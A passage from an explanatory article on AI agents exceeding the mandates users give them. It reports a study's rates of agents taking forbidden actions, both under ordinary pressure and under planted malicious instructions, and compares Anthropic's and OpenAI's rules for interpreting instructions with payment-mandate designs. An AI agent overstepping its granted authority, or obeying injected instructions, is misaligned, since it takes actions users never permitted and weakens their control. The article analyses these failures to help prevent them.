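In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more often under an ordinary pressure (23.5% of runs) than when somebody had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Protecting a mandate from attackers therefore deals with only part of the problem.

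Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task. But they didn't randomly assign which agents consulted the user, so part of the difference may exist because agents asked more often when the limit was easier to notice. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, since she always replied, knew exactly what she wanted and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed.

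None of these rates measures how often agents overstep in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and added pressures that make overstepping more likely, which probably raises the rate. They also counted only the forbidden actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others.

### How developers tell models to read instructions

A model has to interpret any mandate it receives, and its developer can influence how it does so. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want new arguments.

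Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the goal behind a request and the standards the user hasn't mentioned. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs but needn't fix them. The agent on the forum missed this distinction between noticing something useful and having permission to act on it.

When a request is genuinely ambiguous, Claude should ask for clarification. During long tasks, where waiting for a reply takes time, the constitution suggests that Claude find a way to ask someone while it keeps working, or make choices that are easy to reverse. It recommends particular caution just before a destructive action, because pausing is most likely to be worth the delay then.

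OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company treats an instruction as usually the best evidence of what a person values, and expects models to use judgement about anything the instruction doesn't cover. In a version from September 2025, which was more specific about agents, OpenAI told models to take actions with real side effects only within a scope agreed with the user, in effect a mandate the model helps to draw up. The scope included which smaller goals to pursue, what the models could spend and how to handle ambiguity.

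Both companies therefore treat an instruction as evidence of intent, not a complete statement of it. They differ mainly in how much they spell out. Anthropic describes several layers of a request and gives examples of misreading each, while OpenAI's new version removes much of its detailed guidance on style and relies more on general values. Both approaches are closer to the Restatement's reasonable reader than to a program that checks constraints.

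Even good rules for interpreting instructions can't supply details that only the user knows, and a model may not follow the rules it has. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI exceeded their authority. Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in 45.6% of runs, more than any other model, and still exceeded its authority in some runs. OpenAI published its new Model Spec after the study, so the results don't show whether the new spec helps.

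### Which open details each design can handle

These designs are good at different things, so the best one depends partly on why a detail is open.

| Design | Underconstrained | Underexpressed | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent Mandate (AP2 0.1) | The agent or merchant picks | Repeating the request may expose the omission | The merchant can show the user real options |
| Open mandate (AP2 0.2) | The list of acceptable items leaves the agent free | Works if a constraint exists and somebody includes it | The user decides only if somebody calls her back |
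| Delegation envelope | The agent acts alone inside the envelope | An empty field prompts a question | A question or referral lets a person decide |
| Developers' reading rules | The model picks a sensible default | The model infers common wishes and may ask about private ones | The model can offer options or ask |

The open mandate works best for underconstrained details. If a user would be equally happy with any of 40 pairs of seats, she can list them all, and a program can confirm that the agent bought one of them. But if she forgot to exclude the seats behind the pillar, an underexpressed detail, the program will accept those too. A brief-back is more likely to catch this omission.

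When the user hasn't decided on a detail, the designs help only if they bring her back before the agent commits. For example, a user who can't choose between side and centre seats could sign a mandate that lets the agent buy any of ten central pairs for at most $1,000 in total. If only side seats are left, the agent could hold two and send her a photograph of the view. This works only if the box office allows holds and she looks at her phone before the hold expires.
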